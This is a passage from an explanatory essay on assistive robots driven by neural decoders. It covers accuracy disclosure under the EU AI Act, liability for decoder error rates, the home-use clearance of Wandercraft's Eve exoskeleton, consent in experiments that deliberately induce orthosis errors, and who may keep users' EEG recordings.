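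Unlike the American rules, the AI Act would require makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the systems are and which measure of accuracy was used. An AI-based decoder in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Powered wheelchairs are usually in the lowest-risk class of medical devices, which needs no such assessment, so the rule would not cover many of them.

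The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for these products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed taking medical devices out of the direct scope of most of the high-risk rules. In December 2026, a maker has no duty under the Act to declare a decoder's accuracy, whichever date applies. Users would also learn little from a single accuracy figure, because a decoder can label most moments correctly and still mishandle half of all changes of gesture.

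### When the only defect is an error rate

A decoder's defect can be harder to prove in court than a broken spring, because it may exist only as a pattern across thousands of movements, each of which could have been an ordinary error.

US reporting rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling, according to Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart A—General Provisions*. If a maker claims that a prosthesis misreads 1% of movements and it misreads 5%, the device has malfunctioned, but if it misreads exactly 1%, the maker could argue that no single error is a malfunction. If the maker claimed no error rate, there would be no figure to compare the device against, although it must still "perform as intended". A serious injury is reportable whether or not the device met its specifications.

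Device records can reveal a raised error rate quickly. Suppose that a prosthesis makes 1,080 movements a day, or 7,560 a week, and the maker claims an error rate of 1%. If errors are independent, the expected weekly number is about 76, with a standard deviation of

√(7,560 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 8.7.

A true rate of 1.5% would give about 113 errors, more than four standard deviations above the number expected at the claimed rate. In practice, errors come in clusters, for example on a day when an electrode slips, so investigators would need several weeks of data. They would also need to know which movements were wrong, which the device often cannot record by itself.

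#### Linking the rate to one injury

Even with clear proof that a decoder's error rate is higher than promised, an injured person may be unable to show that the excess caused the accident. If the rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, a third of the errors are extra. When the hand drops a cup of coffee, the chance that a decoder meeting its specification would not have dropped it is only about 33%. A court that requires the cause to be more likely than not could reject the claim, because the chance passes 50% only when the true rate is more than double the promised one.

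The injured person has a stronger case by pointing to a missing safeguard. The hand could have been designed to require a stronger signal to open while it was holding something. If that change was cheap and would have prevented the spill, its absence caused the injury, whether the overall error rate was 1% or 1.5%.

The new Product Liability Directive also makes such claims easier. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the group the product is meant for, so an error rate that is tolerable in a game controller could make a leg exoskeleton defective.

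Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, they must presume that the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, courts must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The maker can try to rebut this, perhaps with the same one-in-three calculation. A maker that had measured the error rate itself would have trouble arguing that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The user can claim compensation, and so can a visitor burned by the coffee.

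In the United States, a maker's liability depends mainly on state law. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, or whether the maker gave adequate warnings. FDA clearance as a class II device usually doesn't prevent such a lawsuit. The Supreme Court allowed claims over a cleared device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) it blocked many claims over devices that had passed FDA's stricter approval process.

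### Eve and the missing therapist

Until recently, Wandercraft's self-balancing exoskeletons were used only with a trained professional present. In 2023, its Atalante X had clearance for use in rehabilitation institutions under a trained operator, according to Innolitics' *Atalante X*, a copy of the FDA documents. FDA cleared the company's Eve exoskeleton on 3 August 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Wandercraft (2026) announced that people could use Eve at home with a trained companion, and set its US launch for 17 September.

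FDA cleared Eve as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, the usual route for class II devices. Other exoskeletons were already in use outside the clinic, including the Indego, which was cleared for people with spinal cord injuries from the upper chest down to use with a trained companion. But Indego users hold a walker, crutches or a cane, so many can partly catch themselves if they fall. Eve needs no such support, and its clearance covers injuries at any level if the person can operate the remote control. Some of its users will be unable to control their trunk or break a fall.

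The companion takes over much of the therapist's work. Wandercraft's *A new way to move* says the companion must stay within arm's reach whenever the user walks and help them out of the exoskeleton if anything goes wrong. Companions have to pass a physical test showing that they can keep hold of the device if the user loses balance. The user and companion train together in five sessions of about two hours each, over as little as a week, and then pass an assessment that includes emergencies.

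A simple calculation shows why arm's reach matters. Treat the user as a rigid body of mass *m* whose centre of mass is at height *h*, leaning at an angle θ. A companion who pushes at right angles to the body at height *H* needs a force of

*m* × *g* × *h* × sin θ / *H*,

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 100-kilogram user, Eve's limit, with *h* = 1 metre and *H* = 1.2 metres, the companion needs about 71 newtons at a lean of 5 degrees and 280 newtons at 20 degrees. That is the difference between holding 7 kilograms and holding 29. The exoskeleton's own weight would add to both figures, and stopping a body that is already falling takes more force than holding it still.

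Wandercraft has relied on someone's grip as a safeguard before. In its 2025 warning about the Atalante X, it told operators to keep a hand on the handles. An operator in a clinic may do this every working day with colleagues nearby, but a companion at home may be a tired relative with ten hours of training.

Wandercraft reduces the danger by restricting where Eve can go. The floor must be level, firm, dry and smooth. Wandercraft prohibits using it on ramps, slopes and stairs, in crowds and parking lots, and to cross public streets, because it walks too slowly to cross them safely. The rules are sensible, but people will break some of them. A home may have a sloping path between the door and the patio, and a companion may leave the room to answer the phone. The maker can foresee this, so a warning alone is a weak substitute for software that detects a slope and stops Eve from stepping onto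 it.

The duty to report incidents is also weaker at home. A rehabilitation hospital must report a serious injury, but at home neither the user nor the companion has to tell anyone, and Wandercraft's duty begins only when it learns of the injury. The company could close much of this gap by teaching companions what to report and by contacting users regularly. It should ask about injuries, near-falls and unexplained stops, and about swelling or skin damage that appears days later.

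The clearance was based on a trial at three American sites, one of them run by the Kessler Foundation (2026), a rehabilitation research charity. Wandercraft says that participants met the main goals for walking performance and daily activities. Its announcement does not give the number of participants, falls or device errors. The special controls require Eve's labelling to summarise the adverse events in the trial, and a prospective user should read that summary before deciding.

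### Consent to errors that researchers cause

Researchers sometimes have to produce the wrong movements that companies try to prevent. The eight students in the orthosis experiment gave written consent and learned that they could stop at any time without consequences. They came to the laboratory days beforehand to check that the orthosis fitted. They felt the errors in a training session before the main runs. Kueper and colleagues report that the experiment lasted 4.9 hours on average, with a 15-minute break after five runs, and paid €10 an hour.

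The students knew what kind of error was coming but not when. The timing had to be uncertain because a person who knows that the fifth movement will reverse has little reason to be surprised. The researchers did not need to hide the kind of error, since the students still produced brain responses that software could classify.

Researchers shouldn't conceal the risk from participants, even though they have a scientific reason to want less warning, which is that it may make the experiment unrealistic. The students stood waiting for reversals, whereas someone drinking tea at home isn't expecting one. The first completely unexpected error might produce a different brain response in that person, and perhaps a startled jerk of the arm.

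Researchers can preserve much of the surprise by asking participants to consent to a range of possible errors. They could tell participants that any session may contain from zero to ten errors, and that no error will exceed a stated force, speed and angle. They could also let participants feel the strongest permitted error beforehand. Some sessions would contain no errors, so that participants don't come to expect one every time.

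#### Why the right to stop is not enough

The right to stop protects a participant only from later errors. In the orthosis experiment, the reversal was usually over before the student squeezed the ball, so a harmful one would have injured the student before they could object. Protection from a single error therefore has to come from limits built into the machine.

Those limits matter much more for people with fragile bones or reduced sensation, and the orthosis results offer these people little reassurance. Even if all eight students finished unhurt, that result would be compatible with an injury risk of up to about 31% per person, by the same calculation as for fractures. The real risk to healthy students was surely far lower, but that judgement rests on knowledge of healthy arms, which doesn't carry over to a bone weakened by years of paralysis.

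Researchers still have good reason to include people with spinal cord injuries eventually. In the live robot-arm study, four of the eight participants with these injuries produced no detectable error response. If researchers test only students, they may develop a safety function that fails for the people who need it most.

Researchers should begin with errors that don't push on the limb. In the leg exoskeleton study by Soriano-Segura and colleagues, a vibration signalled an unwanted start without any movement, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiment the errors came from the decoder's failures. Either method could show whether a participant has a usable brain response before a motor moves their arm the wrong way.

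If a forced movement is still necessary, bone scans and X-rays should come first, as they did in the later part of the veterans' trial. A mechanical clutch could cap the force even if the software failed. With a cuff 25 centimetres from the elbow, a clutch that slips at 3 newton-metres would limit the push to 12 newtons. The safe limit would depend on the person. A fast reversal can also set off a spasm in a muscle affected by a spinal cord injury or stroke, so the speed needs a limit too.

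Participants who cannot feel pain have the right to stop, but they can't rely on pain to know when to use it. Someone else should watch the cuff force and check the skin and joints between runs, with authority to end the session under rules fixed in advance. The checks should continue for several days because some injuries appear late. Nearly five hours of testing with one break would be far too long for many of these participants, especially if they had to stand or sit with a frame pressing on them.

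The consent form would have to state plainly that the participant might break a bone without noticing. The participant's therapist should not be the one to ask for consent, because the participant may be reluctant to disappoint them. In the United States, a study that poses a serious risk to health needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics committee. The ethics committee of a university's computer science department approved the orthosis experiment, which was suitable for a study of healthy students. A study of people with fragile bones needs reviewers who know how such bones break.

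### What an EEG detector could reveal

An error detector worn all day would record more than errors. Its data, combined with the robot's records, could show what the user was doing each time something seemed wrong to them. The brain's response to errors also varies with attention, boredom and perhaps distress or depression. De Visser and colleagues found that a related response was stronger in people who trusted a machine more. EEG can also show drowsiness and signs of epilepsy.

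None of this amounts to reading thoughts, and a single second of EEG is poor evidence of anything. Long recordings are better evidence because averaging reduces noise. Averaging 6,000 responses instead of 60 cuts the remaining noise to a tenth. A company that kept a year of recordings could therefore detect differences in a user's responses that are too small for any live detector to use.

#### Who may keep the recordings

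In the European Union, EEG from a medical device normally counts as health data, so the maker needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. In the United States, federal health privacy law covers a hospital's records but often not those of a company that sells directly to users.

Several states have begun to fill this gap, but they define neural data differently. California's privacy law has covered neural data since January 2025, including measurements of the peripheral nervous system, so it may also protect EMG recordings. Connecticut's definition, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so a maker that studied users' moods without trying to identify anyone might fall outside that provision.

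In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its products. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency and warns against monitoring employees' brains to measure their productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so a user cannot sue a company for ignoring it.

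Research data raises a harder problem because sharing it has real benefits. Kueper and colleagues published the students' EEG and EMG so that laboratories without an orthosis could study the errors, and other teams have learned a good deal from the data. The files carry subject codes instead of names, and the recording date. But EEG differs from person to person, so someone with another recording of the same student might be able to match the two. Nobody can withdraw a file that others have already downloaded. That risk seems small for a few hours of reversals recorded in a laboratory, but publishing months of EEG from somebody's home would be much harder to justify.

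#### Refusing without losing protection

EEG error detection requires the user to wear electrodes, but the maker doesn't have to keep the recordings. The winning software in the orthosis competition analysed only the latest 0.9 seconds of EEG at a time. A device could do the same on its own processor and delete each segment after use. Detection and storage therefore need separate consent, and a user who declines storage should keep the full safety function.

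European data law supports this separation. Consent may not count as freely given if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need the data. A maker may need recordings to improve the detector, but improving future detectors is a different purpose from stopping this user's arm now.

An assistive device should still be safe for people who refuse EEG altogether. Live EEG detectors miss too many errors for makers to treat them as the main protection. Every user, with or without EEG, needs a stop switch they can operate, limits on the device's force and a safe way for it to stop.

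After an injury, the recording might show whether the decoder misread the user, and the user might need it to win compensation. Deleting everything immediately would destroy that evidence. A reasonable compromise is for the device to keep the last minute or so of data and save it only after a fall, an emergency stop or a request from the user. The user should hold the saved copy and decide whether the maker, a clinician or a court receives it, unless a court orders its disclosure.
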